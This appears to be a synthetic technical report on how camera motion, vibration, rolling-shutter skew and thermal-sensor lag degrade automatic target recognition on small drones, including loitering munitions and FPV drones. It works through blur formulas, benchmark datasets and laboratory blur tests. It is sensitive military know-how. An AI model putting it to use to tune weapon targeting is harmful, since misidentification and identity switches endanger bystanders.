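# How motion, vibration and blur on small drones affect automatic target recognition

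## Why small drones see less clearly than the cameras behind their training data

Automatic target recognition is the use of software to find and identify objects in sensor images, usually for a military purpose. On a small drone, the software works on video from a light, cheap camera, and the aircraft's motion spoils part of that video. Engineers train most recognition models on steadier pictures, so a model's accuracy on those pictures may overstate its accuracy on an aircraft that shakes, turns hard or dives. If the drone is a weapon, this loss of accuracy matters to bystanders as well as to the attacker.

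### The aircraft and their cameras

"Small" has no single definition. *Deep Learning for UAV-based Object Detection and Tracking* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) sets the limit at a take-off weight of 30 kilograms, and in its statistics most drones stay in the air for less than an hour. The two kinds of small aircraft that matter most here are loitering munitions and first-person-view (FPV) drones. A loitering munition is an uncrewed aircraft that waits over an area and destroys itself by striking a target. An FPV drone carries a forward camera, usually fixed to the frame, and the pilot flies by its live video. Hobbyists race FPV drones, and armed forces fit them with explosives. In *Human-Piloted Drone Racing* (2021), the pilots use a hand-held remote to command thrust and rates of rotation while watching the video.

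The fullest public descriptions of such cameras come from civil drone racing. Racing drones are an extreme case, since a winged munition cruising in calm air moves far less violently, but they show how much motion a camera on a light frame can undergo. *Race Against the Machine* (Bosello, Aguiari and colleagues, 2023) gives the design of an 870-gram racing drone whose two cameras share one mount on the frame. In the recordings, the drone accelerated at more than 7 g and rotated at up to 20 radians per second, or just over three full turns a second. The camera took 120 frames a second, so at that rotation speed it turned almost ten degrees between frames.

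In *MonoRace*, Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) raced a 966-gram drone with a single camera on a flexible plastic mount. The camera's angle changed after impacts and repairs, so the team had to work it out again from flight footage. Hard thrust, structural vibration and sensor noise together drove the accelerometer past its 16 g limit. On the original hardware, the camera cable bent under load and picked up electrical interference, which corrupted between 8% and 75% of the images across ten flights.

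Both teams used the same small sensor, the IMX219, as did the 960-gram racing drone in *Robust Tightly-Coupled Filter-Based Monocular Visual-Inertial State Estimation and Graph-Based Evaluation* (2026). Bosello and colleagues call it one of the most used lightweight embedded cameras on the market. It has a rolling shutter, which records the rows of a picture one after another, whereas a global shutter records them all at once.

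Machine vision can still work in fast flight. The *MonoRace* drone reached 28 meters per second and beat three human champions in a knockout tournament. But its software detected square gates of known size at known places on a mapped track. Telling one type of vehicle from another on an unfamiliar street is much harder, so the racing result is weak evidence that a fast drone could do it.

Ordinary flight also shakes the camera. *A Survey of Practical Design Considerations of Optical Imaging Stabilization Systems* (Dahlin Rodin, de Alcantara Andrade and colleagues, 2019) traces most of the vibration on battery-powered rotorcraft to the propellers. In one set of measurements, a motor running without its propeller produced only low forces. In flight tests on another drone, the rotors caused vibration at about 50 cycles a second, the structure at about 270, and the payload at several frequencies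 between 40 and 320. In a simple trial described in *A Grassroots Remote Sensing Toolkit*, experimenters fixed a phone to a small aircraft with a strip of black tape in view of its camera. The edge of the tape looked sharper once they switched off the engine and let the aircraft glide.

Wind also disturbs light aircraft more because they have little mass to resist a gust. The survey cites a comparison in which the roll angle of a small drone varied about twice as much as that of a Cessna 172, a four-seat airplane, carrying the same type of camera. Damping and stabilization reduce the shaking but add weight, and Wu and colleagues note that a small drone's load is strictly limited in weight, volume and power.

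It is not well established how much a given amount of vibration degrades image quality. Dahlin Rodin and colleagues found few studies of this on small drones, and *An Active Vibration Isolation and Compensation System for Improving Optical Image Quality* reports that the literature still shows no clear relationship between vibration amplitude and image quality.

### Four disturbances in the image

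Ego-motion, the motion of the camera itself, affects a video in four ways that need separate names because they have different remedies.

Jitter is small, rapid shaking of the picture from frame to frame. Individual frames may be sharp even though the scene shifts between them.

Motion blur happens within a single frame. If the image moves across the sensor during the exposure time, while the sensor is gathering light, every point leaves a streak. Bosello and colleagues recorded their flights with both automatic exposure, which gave brighter pictures with more blur, and a fixed exposure of 2.5 milliseconds, which gave darker pictures with little blur. The same vibration can cause jitter, blur or both. In a simulation that Dahlin Rodin and colleagues describe, vibration fast enough to complete a cycle within the exposure degraded the image by about the same amount regardless of its exact frequency.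 With slower vibration, the damage depended on when the exposure began, so a sharp frame could follow a blurred one.

Rolling-shutter distortion occurs because the sensor records the image row by row. The camera moves before the sensor reaches the bottom row, so a vertical edge leans or, under vibration, becomes wavy, even if the picture is sharp.

The remaining disturbance is rapid change of view. In a hard turn, an object jumps across the frame or leaves it. In a dive, it grows larger in the frame, and the camera may show its roof at one moment and its side soon after. A short exposure and a global shutter do not prevent this, because the view changes between frames even when each frame is accurate.

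### What the software does, and how it fails

Recognition covers both detection, which means finding an object in an image, and classification, which means naming its type. A typical detector draws a box around each object it finds and attaches a class, such as "truck", and a confidence value. Tracking means following the same object from frame to frame.

Lock-on tracking is a narrower function. A person selects a region of the image, and the software follows that region without identifying what it contains. The closest academic task is single-object tracking, in which a program receives a box around a target in the first frame and must find that target in every later frame. Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2020), in *Detection and Tracking Meet Drones Challenge*, also call it "model-free" tracking. The target can be a car, a pedestrian or an animal, and the program does not need to know its category.

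These functions can fail in three ways. The software can miss a target. It can mislabel an object, for instance by classifying a farm truck as a military one. Or it can lose a tracked object, or switch to a neighboring one without flagging the error. Researchers call this last error an identity switch, and how often it happens depends heavily on the tracking method. In *The Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Benchmark*, Du, Qi and colleagues (2018) gave eight trackers identical detections from the same drone footage and counted between 541 and 14,301 switches per tracker.

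Camera motion makes swaps more likely because many trackers look for an object near its last position or where its past motion would put it. When the view jumps, a similar vehicle may be closer to that place than the right one. The review *Correlation Filters for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle-Based Aerial Tracking* (2020) describes a test set built on this principle, UAV123@10fps, which reduces a 30-frame-per-second collection to 10 frames per second so that objects move further between frames and become harder to follow.

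These failures pose different risks to people near a target. A missed target usually means that the attack fails or the operator has to look again. Misnaming can place a civilian vehicle in a category that the weapon may strike. An identity switch is dangerous even when every earlier decision was sound, because a person's approval for one vehicle carries over to another. Lock-on tracking does not prevent this, because it does not check what the object is. Adding a detector helps only partly. LZZ-ECO, the winning tracker in a 2018 drone contest described by Zhu and colleagues, used one to find its target again after strong camera motion. But a detector that looks for "car" in a row of parked cars will find several candidates.

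A miss can do harm as well, if the overlooked object is a person whose presence should have stopped the attack.

### How researchers score recognition

The basic measure is intersection over union (IoU), which is the overlap of the predicted box and the true box divided by the total area they cover together. If a car fills 20 by 10 pixels and the predicted box is the same size but 5 pixels too far to the right, the boxes share 150 square pixels and together cover 250, so the IoU is 0.6. On a car of 100 by 50 pixels, the same 5-pixel error gives an IoU of about 0.9. Most cars seen from a drone are closer in size to the smaller one.

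A predicted box counts as correct if it has the right class and its IoU reaches a chosen threshold. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of the real objects that it found. Suppose the test images contain two trucks and the detector reports three. Ranked from most to least confident, its boxes are correct, wrong and correct. Counting only the first box, precision is 1 and recall is ½. Counting all three, precision is ⅔ and recall is 1. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, here ½ × 1 + ½ × ⅔, or about 0.83. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the average precisions for all classes, so if the same detector scores 0.50 on cars, its mAP over the two classes is about 0.67.

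Scores measured at different IoU thresholds can't be compared directly, because the threshold changes the result a great deal. Under mAP@0.5, a detected box counts as correct if its IoU with the labelled box is at least 0.5. A stricter version averages the score over ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. Zhu and colleagues report that the best entry in the 2020 contest for drone images scored 34.6 out of 100 under the stricter version and 58.2 at the 0.5 threshold alone. Du and colleagues used a threshold of 0.7.

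mAP also doesn't distinguish between types of error. It falls when a detector misses a truck, labels it as a bus, or draws its box slightly out of place. If blur cuts a detector's mAP by ten points, that figure alone doesn't show whether the detector is missing more vehicles or misclassifying more of them, and the difference matters a great deal to bystanders.

### How calm is the training footage?

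A model's accuracy tends to fall when it receives images unlike those it was trained on. This mismatch is called distribution shift. *Deep Learning-Based Object Detection in Maritime Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Imagery* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives it as a reason why models trained on general photographs do not transfer directly to drone images. The paper also notes that fast, low flight blurs the image and that a strong breeze shakes the camera. Training on drone footage removes part of the mismatch, but it removes the part due to motion only if the drone that filmed the footage moved like the one that will use the model.

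Two datasets dominate this field. VisDrone, described by Zhu and colleagues, has 263 video clips and 10,209 still images from 14 Chinese cities, with more than 2.5 million hand-drawn boxes around people and vehicles. UAVDT, from Du and colleagues, has about 80,000 labeled frames of urban traffic. Of the 28 drone-specific detectors that Wu and colleagues list, 20 used one or both. Both datasets were still in use in 2026, when *Hybrid Visual Telemetry for Bandwidth-Constrained Robotic Vision* used VisDrone as its main benchmark and UAVDT as its second.

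Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Breaking Smooth-Motion Assumptions* that the drones used for both collections mostly hovered high up or cruised slowly while filming, so the camera moved smoothly. They were introducing a rival benchmark, DynUAV, which gave them a reason to describe the older ones as less demanding. The original descriptions of the two collections only partly support their claim.

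The equipment fits their account. VisDrone's crews flew DJI Mavic and Phantom drones, and UAVDT's flew a DJI Inspire 2. These are camera drones built to take steady pictures, unlike racing drones with a camera fixed to the frame. The crews largely filmed streets, crossings and highways from above, which seldom requires violent maneuvers. Ye and colleagues also found that the great majority of objects in both collections keep a single unbroken track from first appearance to last. This suggests steady footage, but tracks also break when buildings or other vehicles block the view, so the count does not isolate camera motion.

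However, drone datasets also contain motion and blur. Zhu and colleagues say that drone flight brings "considerable motion blurs" into recorded video, and they list abrupt camera motion among the difficulties for trackers. Du and colleagues name fast flight and camera rotation as challenges, and they mark camera rotation in 30 of their 50 single-object sequences and object blur in 23. UAVDT also includes footage from 10 to 30 meters, so not all of it was filmed from high up.

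The two accounts can be reconciled. A label such as "camera rotation" means that the camera turned, but not how fast, so it applies to both a smooth pan from a hovering drone and a violent roll. VisDrone and UAVDT seem to contain some blur and a good deal of gentle camera movement, but probably little of the hard shaking and turning that a camera on a light frame undergoes.

Several other collections also favor steady footage. *AU-AIR* (2020) filmed a road junction in Denmark "on windless days", and *AirVT-15k* (2026) shot its own footage with a camera mechanically stabilized on three axes. DTB70, a tracking benchmark, is one exception. It concentrates on severe camera motion, but it has about 15,800 frames against VisDrone's 179,264.

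A low score on drone footage does not by itself show that motion harmed recognition. A detector called R-FCN scored 70 on the hard portion of KITTI, a collection of road scenes filmed from a car, but only 34 on UAVDT, a collection of drone footage, even though Du and colleagues had trained it on examples from UAVDT. They attributed the difference to small objects and cluttered backgrounds.

High scores on VisDrone and UAVDT do not measure how accurate a model would be on a shaking or diving aircraft. In both datasets, the training and test videos come from different places but share similar scenes and conditions, so a high score shows only that the model can handle another street filmed in much the same way.

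## Calculating blur and distortion from the aircraft's motion

How far a point smears in the image can be calculated with simple geometry from the camera's lens, its exposure time and the aircraft's motion. The calculation shows which motions degrade the image of a target most, and at what range.

Blur length is the number of pixels that an image point travels during one exposure. It depends on the focal length, which is easiest to use in pixels. The focal length in pixels is the distance from the lens to the sensor divided by the width of one pixel. For an ordinary lens, it equals half the image width in pixels divided by the tangent of half the field of view. A camera with an image 1280 pixels wide and a 90° field of view therefore has a focal length of 640 pixels, since the tangent of 45° is 1. The examples below use this camera, with an image 720 pixels high, unless stated otherwise.

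### Rotation and sideways flight

A point slightly off the center of the view appears at a distance from the image center equal to its angle, in radians, times the focal length. If the camera turns, that angle changes at the rate of the turn, so:

*blur length = focal length × angular rate × exposure time*

A turn of 100° per second is 1.75 radians per second, which moves points near the center of the image at about 1,120 pixels per second. They smear by about 11 pixels in a 1/100-second exposure and by about 1 pixel in a 1/1000-second exposure. The smear does not depend on distance, so a car 20 meters away and a house a kilometer away smear equally. The smear grows toward the left and right edges, and at the edge of a 90° view it is twice as long as at the center. If the camera instead rotates about the lens's axis at the same rate, the center stays sharp and a point 300 pixels from it smears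 by about 5 pixels in 1/100 of a second.

Aircraft differ greatly in how fast they turn their cameras. *Optical Transfer Functions for Image Motion and Vibration* gives 60,000 microradians per second (3.4° per second) as typical for an unstabilized airborne camera on vibration isolators. At that speed, the example camera's image would blur by 0.4 pixels in 1/100 of a second. The racing drone that Bosello and colleagues flew reached 20 radians per second. If the example camera turned across its view that fast, the image would blur by 32 pixels even in 2.5 milliseconds.

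Magnification increases blur, just as faster rotation does. With a 10° field of view, the focal length rises to about 7,300 pixels, and even the calm rotation rate of 3.4° per second causes more than 4 pixels of blur.

In sideways flight, the object shifts relative to the camera by speed × exposure time. By similar triangles, its image shifts by that distance times the focal length, divided by the distance to the object:

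*blur length = focal length × speed × exposure time ÷ distance*

When the example camera moves at 20 meters per second, 100 meters from the scene, the image smears by 1.3 pixels in 1/100 of a second. A rotation of 11.5° per second would cause the same smear, and a light aircraft can easily turn that fast in a gust. This is consistent with *Optical Transfer Functions for Image Motion and Vibration*, which states that the largest errors usually come from rotational vibration. If the target is also moving, the formula uses its speed relative to the camera.

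Mapping crews use the sideways formula in reverse. A guide from NTNU, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, divides the ground distance covered by one pixel by the drone's speed to find the longest exposure that keeps blur under a pixel. Its author planned to fly in Svalbard at 30 kilometers per hour, with each pixel covering about 2 centimeters of ground. In the weak October light, the camera chose exposures between 1/320 and 1/400 of a second, which would have caused up to 1.3 pixels of blur at that speed. The author slowed to 18 kilometers per hour, and the pictures were sharp. The rule covers only forward motion and doesn't account for blur from the drone rocking.

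### The dive

In a dive straight at a target, the camera moves toward the scene instead of across it. The aim point keeps its place in the image, and everything else moves outward from it. An object to one side of the aim point appears *r* pixels away from it, where *r* is the focal length times the sideways distance, divided by the range. During the exposure the range shrinks by speed × exposure time, and *r* grows by almost exactly the same fraction:

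*blur length = r × speed × exposure time ÷ range*

A drone diving at 30 meters per second covers 0.3 meters in 1/100 of a second. A point 300 pixels from the aim point therefore smears by 1.5 pixels at a range of 60 meters and by 9 pixels at 10 meters. Turning at 100° per second causes 11 pixels of blur at either range. The dive blur at that point equals the rotation blur only at about 8 meters, roughly a quarter of a second before impact.

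A point 300 pixels out is rarely on the target, and the target matters more for recognition. The table covers a vehicle 4 meters across, with the aim point at its middle and the same speed and exposure time.

| Range | Width of the vehicle | Dive blur at its edge | Blur from turning at 100° per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 43 pixels | 0.1 pixels | 11 pixels (26% of its width) |
| 30 m | 85 pixels | 0.4 pixels | 11 pixels (13%) |
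| 10 m | 256 pixels | 3.8 pixels | 11 pixels (4%) |

Closing speed alone hardly blurs the target. Even at 10 meters, the smear at the vehicle's edge is only 1.5% of the vehicle's width. Blur from rotation matters most at long range, where the vehicle is small in the image. An 11-pixel blur covers about a meter of the vehicle at 60 meters, but 17 centimeters at 10 meters.

In a dive, objects to the side of the target blur more than the target does. At a range of 10 meters, a third of a second before impact, a person standing just under 5 meters from the aim point appears about 300 pixels from it in the image. The person is smeared by 9 pixels, more than a quarter of their width in the image.

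The table assumes a straight path. A drone also rotates when it corrects its course or shakes on the way down, and at 60 meters, even 10° of rotation per second causes ten times as much blur as the dive itself does at the vehicle's edge. If the camera does not point along the flight path, the still point moves away from the middle of the picture and may lie outside it.

### What blur removes from an image

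Optical engineers use the modulation transfer function to describe how much of a target's detail survives blur, which the blur length in pixels does not show. The function gives the fraction of contrast that remains in a pattern of light and dark stripes, depending on how fine the stripes are. Below, *p* is the distance in pixels from one dark stripe to the next, and the stripes are perpendicular to the direction of motion.

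Steady motion spreads each point evenly along a line, so the blur kernel is a straight streak. If the streak has length *L*, stripes that run at right angles to the motion and repeat every distance *p* have their contrast multiplied by sin(π*L*/*p*) ÷ (π*L*/*p*), the sinc function. Each pixel records the average brightness along the streak, so a streak much shorter than *p* changes little. When *L* equals *p*, every pixel averages one whole light stripe and one whole dark one, and the pattern turns an even gray. Still finer stripes reappear faintly, with light and dark swapped. Stripes parallel to the motion keep their full contrast, which is why a blurred picture can have sharp edges in one direction.

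The 11-pixel smear erases stripes spaced 11 pixels apart, while stripes spaced 22 pixels apart keep 64% of their contrast. At 60 meters, the vehicle's 0.7-meter wheels are only 7 or 8 pixels across, so the smear blends them into the bodywork. The vehicle's 43-pixel outline remains visible, but its ends are blurred. Blur should therefore make a vehicle hard to identify before it makes one hard to detect, although only tests on real detectors can confirm this.

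Vibration produces a different blur kernel. *Modulation Transfer Function in Optical and Electro-Optical Systems* (Boreman, 2001) explains that an object in regular vibration slows and reverses at each end of its swing, so it spends more time near the ends than in the middle. Its image is therefore bright at both ends and fainter between them. If the vibration completes many cycles within the exposure, the remaining contrast is J0(2π*A*/*p*), where *A* is the amplitude, or half the full swing. J0 is a Bessel function, which starts at 1, falls through zero and then oscillates in ever smaller waves.

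Real shaking usually mixes many frequencies. Optical engineers call its random part jitter even within one exposure, but elsewhere in this text jitter means shaking from frame to frame. Opticks' *Dynamic Contributors to the MTF*, a page of software documentation, models the mixture as a Gaussian (a bell curve). The remaining contrast is exp(−2(π*σ*/*p*)²), where *σ* is the typical (root-mean-square) distance of the point from its average position. No pattern loses all its contrast, but fine detail fades quickly.

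The next table compares a steady smear of 10 pixels, a vibration that sweeps across the same 10 pixels, and random shaking with the same root-mean-square size as the vibration, about 3.5 pixels.

| Stripe spacing | Contrast left after steady motion | After fast vibration | After random shaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 pixels | 90% | 85% | 86% |
| 20 pixels | 64% | 47% | 55% |
| 10 pixels | 0% | 30%, light and dark swapped | 9% |

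The kind of motion hardly matters for coarse detail. *Diagnosing space telescope misalignment and jitter using stellar images* (2008) derives the reason for very small movements, where only the average shift of the image and its spread in each direction affect the result, not the exact path. This holds only while the movement is much smaller than the spot the optics produce from a point of light. The last row of the table shows how much the three cases differ once the movement is as large as the detail.

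Vollmerhausen, Friedman and colleagues (2007), in *Modeling the blur associated with vibration and motion*, judge the Gaussian approximation reasonably accurate for vibration in most cases, but they warn that leaving out motion blur causes substantial errors in models of search tasks. A drone that turns while it vibrates has both kinds of blur. *Analysis of Dynamic Modulation Transfer Function for Complex Image Motion* (2019) states that multiplying the two contrast figures does not give the correct result for this mixture. The paper derives a joint formula for steady motion plus a single vibration, and its results differ from those of a simulated optical system by less than 5% on average.

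Researchers disagree about how much blur is harmless. In *UAV Image Blur*, Sieberth, Wackrow and Chandler cite an earlier claim that blur of more than 2 pixels is significant, but conclude from their own trials that 2 pixels is too little to disturb the detection and measurement of survey targets. Those targets are large, high-contrast marks, so the finding may not apply to a distant vehicle a few dozen pixels wide.

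### Fast and slow vibration

A vibration counts as fast if it completes at least one cycle during the exposure, and slow otherwise. In the simulation that Dahlin Rodin and colleagues describe, how much slow vibration degraded the image depended on when the exposure began.

If the camera rocks by 0.1° to either side 50 times a second, the image moves 1.1 pixels each way, or 2.2 pixels in all. An exposure of 1/100 of a second lasts half a cycle. If the exposure starts at one end of the swing, the image moves the full 2.2 pixels, but if it starts in the middle, the image moves out and back over only 1.1. During an exposure of 1/1000 of a second, the image moves at most about 0.35 pixels, in the middle of the swing, and almost none at the ends. If the camera rocked by the same angle 500 times a second, the image would move across the full 2.2 pixels during the longer exposure, whenever the exposure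 started.

A slow vibration therefore has no fixed transfer function. *Image resolution limits resulting from mechanical vibrations. Part III* treats the size of the blur as random and calculates the contrast numerically. Boreman describes a related calculation of how many exposures a camera needs to get one "lucky shot" with no more than a chosen amount of blur. Because the blur varies, someone evaluating a recognition system on a vibrating drone can infer little from a few sharp frames about the frames in between.

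Slow vibration also produces a simpler blur. According to *Analysis of Dynamic Modulation Transfer Function for Complex Image Motion*, when the exposure covers a quarter of a vibration cycle, the motion is close enough to steady to use the sinc formula. A study of space telescopes, *Mitigating effects of telescope jitter through differentiable forward-modeling* (2026), likewise treats any sufficiently slow shaking as a straight smear. Sieberth and colleagues argue that the short exposures common on drones make nearly all flight blur close to linear. If so, researchers can reasonably simulate it with straight streaks, though this becomes less accurate in low light, when exposures are longer.

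The frequency of a drone's vibration depends mainly on its rotors. *INSANE* (2022), a collection of drone flight data, shows a resonance in the motion sensors that follows motor speed. Vibration also commonly comes from the blades passing over the frame's arms, which produces a spike in many of the vibration graphs in ArduPilot's *Measuring Vibration with IMU Batch Sampler*, a guide for users of the open-source autopilot.

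For *Experimental Evaluation of Damping Suspension Performance for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Camera Equipment* (2026), Lamaka, Katkovsky and colleagues fixed a camera rigidly to a DJI Matrice 300, a commercial quadcopter, and measured how its viewing angle shook. The strongest vibration was at about 45 cycles a second when the drone flew at 1.5 to 2.5 meters per second, and at about 55 when it flew at 5 to 7. Other peaks, below 15 cycles a second, grew with flight speed, possibly because of wind. On another multirotor, *Propeller damage detection, classification and estimation in multirotor vehicles* (2024) found a peak at about 83 cycles a second, close to the calculated rotor speed. The spectrum was similar in hovering and in aggressive maneuvers. Vibration Research, a supplier of vibration-testing equipment, recorded a strong peak at around 500 cycles a second on a small drone with three-bladed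 propellers. Since three blades pass in each turn, the rotors were spinning about 167 times a second.

During an exposure of 1/100 of a second, these vibrations complete roughly half a cycle to five cycles, so some count as slow and others as fast. At 1/1000 of a second, none completes more than half a cycle.

These frequencies are examples and do not establish a range for small drones. *Prospects for using drones to test formation-flying CubeSat concepts* (2024) found few published papers with quantitative vibration spectra. Sampling rates also limited which frequencies the studies could detect. Lamaka and colleagues read their motion sensor 170 times a second, so they could detect nothing above 85 cycles a second. The limit in the propeller study was 111, so neither study could have found a line at 500 cycles a second.

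If the camera shifts sideways by a millimeter, the image of a target 60 meters away moves by a hundredth of a pixel, but a tilt of 0.1° moves it by more than a full pixel. Strong vibration measured by an accelerometer therefore does not necessarily blur the image, and angular measurements like those of Lamaka and colleagues are more useful for predicting blur than the more common acceleration records.

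### Leaning and wobbling frames

How far a rolling shutter makes an upright edge lean depends on the readout time, the delay between the top row and the bottom row. When the camera turns sideways, the horizontal offset between those rows follows from the rotation formula, with the readout time in place of the exposure time:

*skew = focal length × angular rate × readout time*

With a readout time of 20 milliseconds, turning at 100° per second shifts the bottom row of the image by about 22 pixels relative to the top. A target 40 rows high in the 720-row image takes up only one-eighteenth of the readout, so its top and bottom are offset by just over 1 pixel. The image and the target both lean by about 1.8°. As the target grows in the frame, its offset in pixels increases, but its shape is no more distorted.

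Shortening the exposure reduces blur but not skew, because it doesn't change the readout time. With an exposure of 1/100 of a second, the same turn smears the small target by 11 pixels and skews it by about 1. At 1/1000 of a second, blur and skew are almost equal.

Turning up or down makes objects look taller or shorter, by about 3% in this example. Rotation around the lens axis bends straight lines. *Geometric Models of Rolling-Shutter Cameras* (Meingast, Geyer and Sastry) illustrates this with a distorted checkerboard. In a dive, the scene expands while the sensor reads the rows. At 30 meters per second and 10 meters from the target, the scale at the bottom of the frame is about 6% larger than at the top.

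Meingast and colleagues suggest ignoring the shutter only if the error stays below one pixel, because measurement noise is about that large. The error for the small target in the example is just over this limit. However, they were concerned with reconstructing three-dimensional geometry, and a detector may well tolerate a larger error.

Readout times vary widely between cameras. The mapping software company Pix4D lists 74 milliseconds for the DJI Phantom 2, 33 for the Phantom 3 and 4, and 30 for the GoPro Hero 4 Black. In *Photogrammetric Accuracy and Modeling of Consumer Cameras*, Vautherin, Schneider-Zapp and colleagues estimate 30 milliseconds for cameras on the Phantom 3 and Inspire 1, and about 2 for the mechanical shutter of a single-lens reflex camera. For the Inspire 1's X5 camera, Pix4D lists 47 milliseconds, compared with their estimate of 30. All of these products are older, so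 the figures are a poor guide to current sensors.

The small target's skew would be 2 pixels with a 33-millisecond readout and nearly 5 with a 74-millisecond one. Sideways flight also causes skew. Pix4D calculates 10 pixels over the frame for a Phantom 2 flying at 8 meters per second, 70 meters above the ground. The drone travels almost 60 centimeters during the readout.

Vibration makes edges wavy instead, an effect video makers call wobble. The number of waves from top to bottom is the vibration frequency times the readout time. With a readout time of 20 milliseconds, a vibration of 50 cycles a second produces one wave per frame, and one of 500 cycles a second produces ten, each 72 rows tall. The slower vibration does little more than shift a target 40 rows high and make it lean slightly, while the faster one can visibly bend it.

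Exposure time determines whether vibration appears as wobble or as blur. Each row records the scene's average position during its exposure. If the exposure spans several complete vibration cycles, all the rows blur in the same way and the wobble disappears. At 500 cycles a second, an exposure of 1/100 of a second spans five cycles and leaves only blur, but at 1/1000 of a second about 64% of the wobble's amplitude remains. Shortening the exposure can therefore make the image sharper but more distorted.

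It is uncertain how often this matters in practice. Tekavec, Oštir and colleagues (2019) write in *A SYSTEM FOR MONITORING OF UAV CAMERA ORIENTATION* that drone mappers usually ignore camera movement during readout, although they lack published research proving that this is safe.

### Why thermal cameras smear

The calculations so far apply to a sensor that collects light for a set time and then resets. An uncooled thermal camera has no exposure time to adjust, and its pixels don't reset between frames. Each pixel, called a microbolometer, is a small heat-sensitive element that warms or cools as the infrared radiation falling on it changes. The camera measures the element's electrical resistance at regular intervals and converts it into a temperature.

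*Pixel-Wise Motion Deblurring of Thermal Videos* (Manikandasriram, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes the delay with the equation *τ* × d*T*/d*t* + *T* = *T*ₛₛ, where *T* is the pixel's current temperature, *T*ₛₛ is the temperature at which it would settle if the scene stood still, and *τ* is the thermal time constant. The pixel's temperature changes quickly at first, then more slowly as it approaches *T*ₛₛ. It completes 63% of the change after one time constant and more than 99% after five.

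To measure *τ*, the team pointed a FLIR A655sc thermal camera at a warm surface and repeatedly moved a cooler board in front of it. A time constant of 11 milliseconds fitted the recorded signal, so a pixel of this camera takes about 55 milliseconds to settle, though other models will differ. The team notes that manufacturers still find it hard to lower the thermal inertia without adding noise.

Each reading contains a fading remainder of what the pixel recorded before, so a moving object leaves a tail on one side. The thermal tail is strongest next to the object and fades away from it, unlike the streak from an ordinary camera, which is even along its length. The tail's characteristic length is the focal length × angular rate × time constant. A thermal image 640 pixels wide with a 90° field of view has a focal length of 320 pixels, so turning at 100° per second gives a characteristic length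 of about 6 pixels. The tail takes roughly 30 pixels to fade to 1%. By comparison, a vehicle 4 meters across would be only 21 pixels wide at 60 meters.

A faster frame rate records the tail more often but does not shorten it. Manikandasriram and colleagues captured a frame every 5 milliseconds, less than half the time constant, and still had heavy blur. Cooled thermal cameras avoid the problem because they count incoming photons and allow a controlled exposure, but they are expensive and their sensors must operate at 77 kelvins (−196 °C). Uncooled cameras have the low price, weight and power consumption that a small drone needs.

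The delay also makes small objects look fainter, because a pixel may not have time to respond fully before the object has passed. At the same rotation rate, a person half a meter wide and 60 meters away crosses any one pixel in less than 5 milliseconds. In that time, the pixel's reading moves only about a third of the way to the person's true temperature, so someone who stands out clearly when the camera is still may look faint when it is turning.

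## Laboratory experiments with artificial blur

Researchers can calculate from geometry how much detail a moving camera loses, but they have to test a detector to measure the loss of accuracy. In the laboratory, they usually start with sharp photographs in which the objects already have hand-drawn boxes, blur copies by a known amount, and run the same detector on both versions. The scene and the light are identical, so any difference in score must come from the blur. Real footage seldom allows this comparison because there is rarely a sharp picture of the same moment.

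Software blurs an image by replacing each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, using weights set by the blur kernel. A straight kernel 11 pixels long produces the same streak as an image that moves 11 pixels at constant speed during the exposure. Researchers can lengthen the kernel step by step and leave everything else unchanged, which is impossible in flight.

### Standard benchmarks

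ImageNet-C, the best-known benchmark of this kind, applies 15 types of damage, including noise, snow and motion blur, to photographs used for testing image classification. Each type has five levels of severity. COCO-C tests object detection by applying the same damage to COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with boxes around 80 kinds of objects. *Improved Handling of Motion Blur in Online Object Detection* (Sayed and Brostow, 2020) points out that the motion blur in both benchmarks consists only of straight streaks.

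The severity levels are not physical units. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) compared how much each level of motion blur changes an image in ImageNet-C and in ARNIQA, a system for rating image quality. Measured by peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher the closer the altered image is to the original, ARNIQA's level 1 left the images unchanged, and its level 5 altered them about as much as ImageNet-C's level 1 (both 23.8 decibels). Structural similarity, another common measure, gave the opposite ranking, with ARNIQA's level 5 more damaging than ImageNet-C's.

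A loss of accuracy "at severity 3" is therefore hard to interpret without the blur length in pixels. *COD10K-C* (2026), a benchmark for finding camouflaged objects, gives lengths of 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 pixels. But its blur is still very simple, because the streaks are always horizontal.

### Simulated camera shake

Sayed and Brostow simulated more varied motion, with cameras in cars and hand-held phones in mind. They tested Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector at the time. The detector's scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the study compares many remedies for blur on the same images.

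Their program made each blur kernel by tracing the path of an imaginary camera that set off in a random direction. At every step, the program changed the camera's velocity with a random push and a pull back toward the starting point, and occasionally added a sudden jerk. The researchers adjusted the strength of these changes to produce three types of motion: trembling, back-and-forth and nearly straight. They simulated five exposure times by using 1/25, 1/10, 1/5, 1/2 or all of the path. For training, they generated 12,000 kernels for each of the 15 combinations of motion type and exposure time.

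The full path had a length of 96 and fitted inside a 128 by 128 pixel square. If the length is also in pixels, the five exposures correspond to paths of about 4, 10, 19, 48 and 96 pixels. A path that doubles back on itself smears the image over a distance shorter than its length.

On sharp COCO images, the unmodified detector scored 58.5 out of 100 in mAP@0.5. Its score fell to 51.0 at the shortest exposure, 32.6 at the second and 4.6 at the longest. The supplement prints identical scores for all three types of motion, so it's unclear from them which type did the most damage. One of its plots suggests it was nearly straight motion, which carries the image further than trembling does. The unmodified detector fell furthest behind the best blur-trained system when the motion was nearly straight and the exposure long.

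The researchers also tested the detector on three existing sets of paired sharp and blurred images.

| Set | Source of the blur | mAP@0.5, sharp | mAP@0.5, blurred | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOPRO | Averaged video frames | 35.85 | 19.64 | 45% |
| RealBlur | Real long exposures | 42.39 | 29.00 | 32% |
| REDS | Averaged video frames | 42.02 | 24.38 | 42% |

Only RealBlur contains blur that formed inside a camera. Two cameras with linked shutters recorded it, one taking a short exposure while the other took a long one. For GOPRO and REDS, a computer produced the blur by averaging consecutive frames from high-speed video of real motion.

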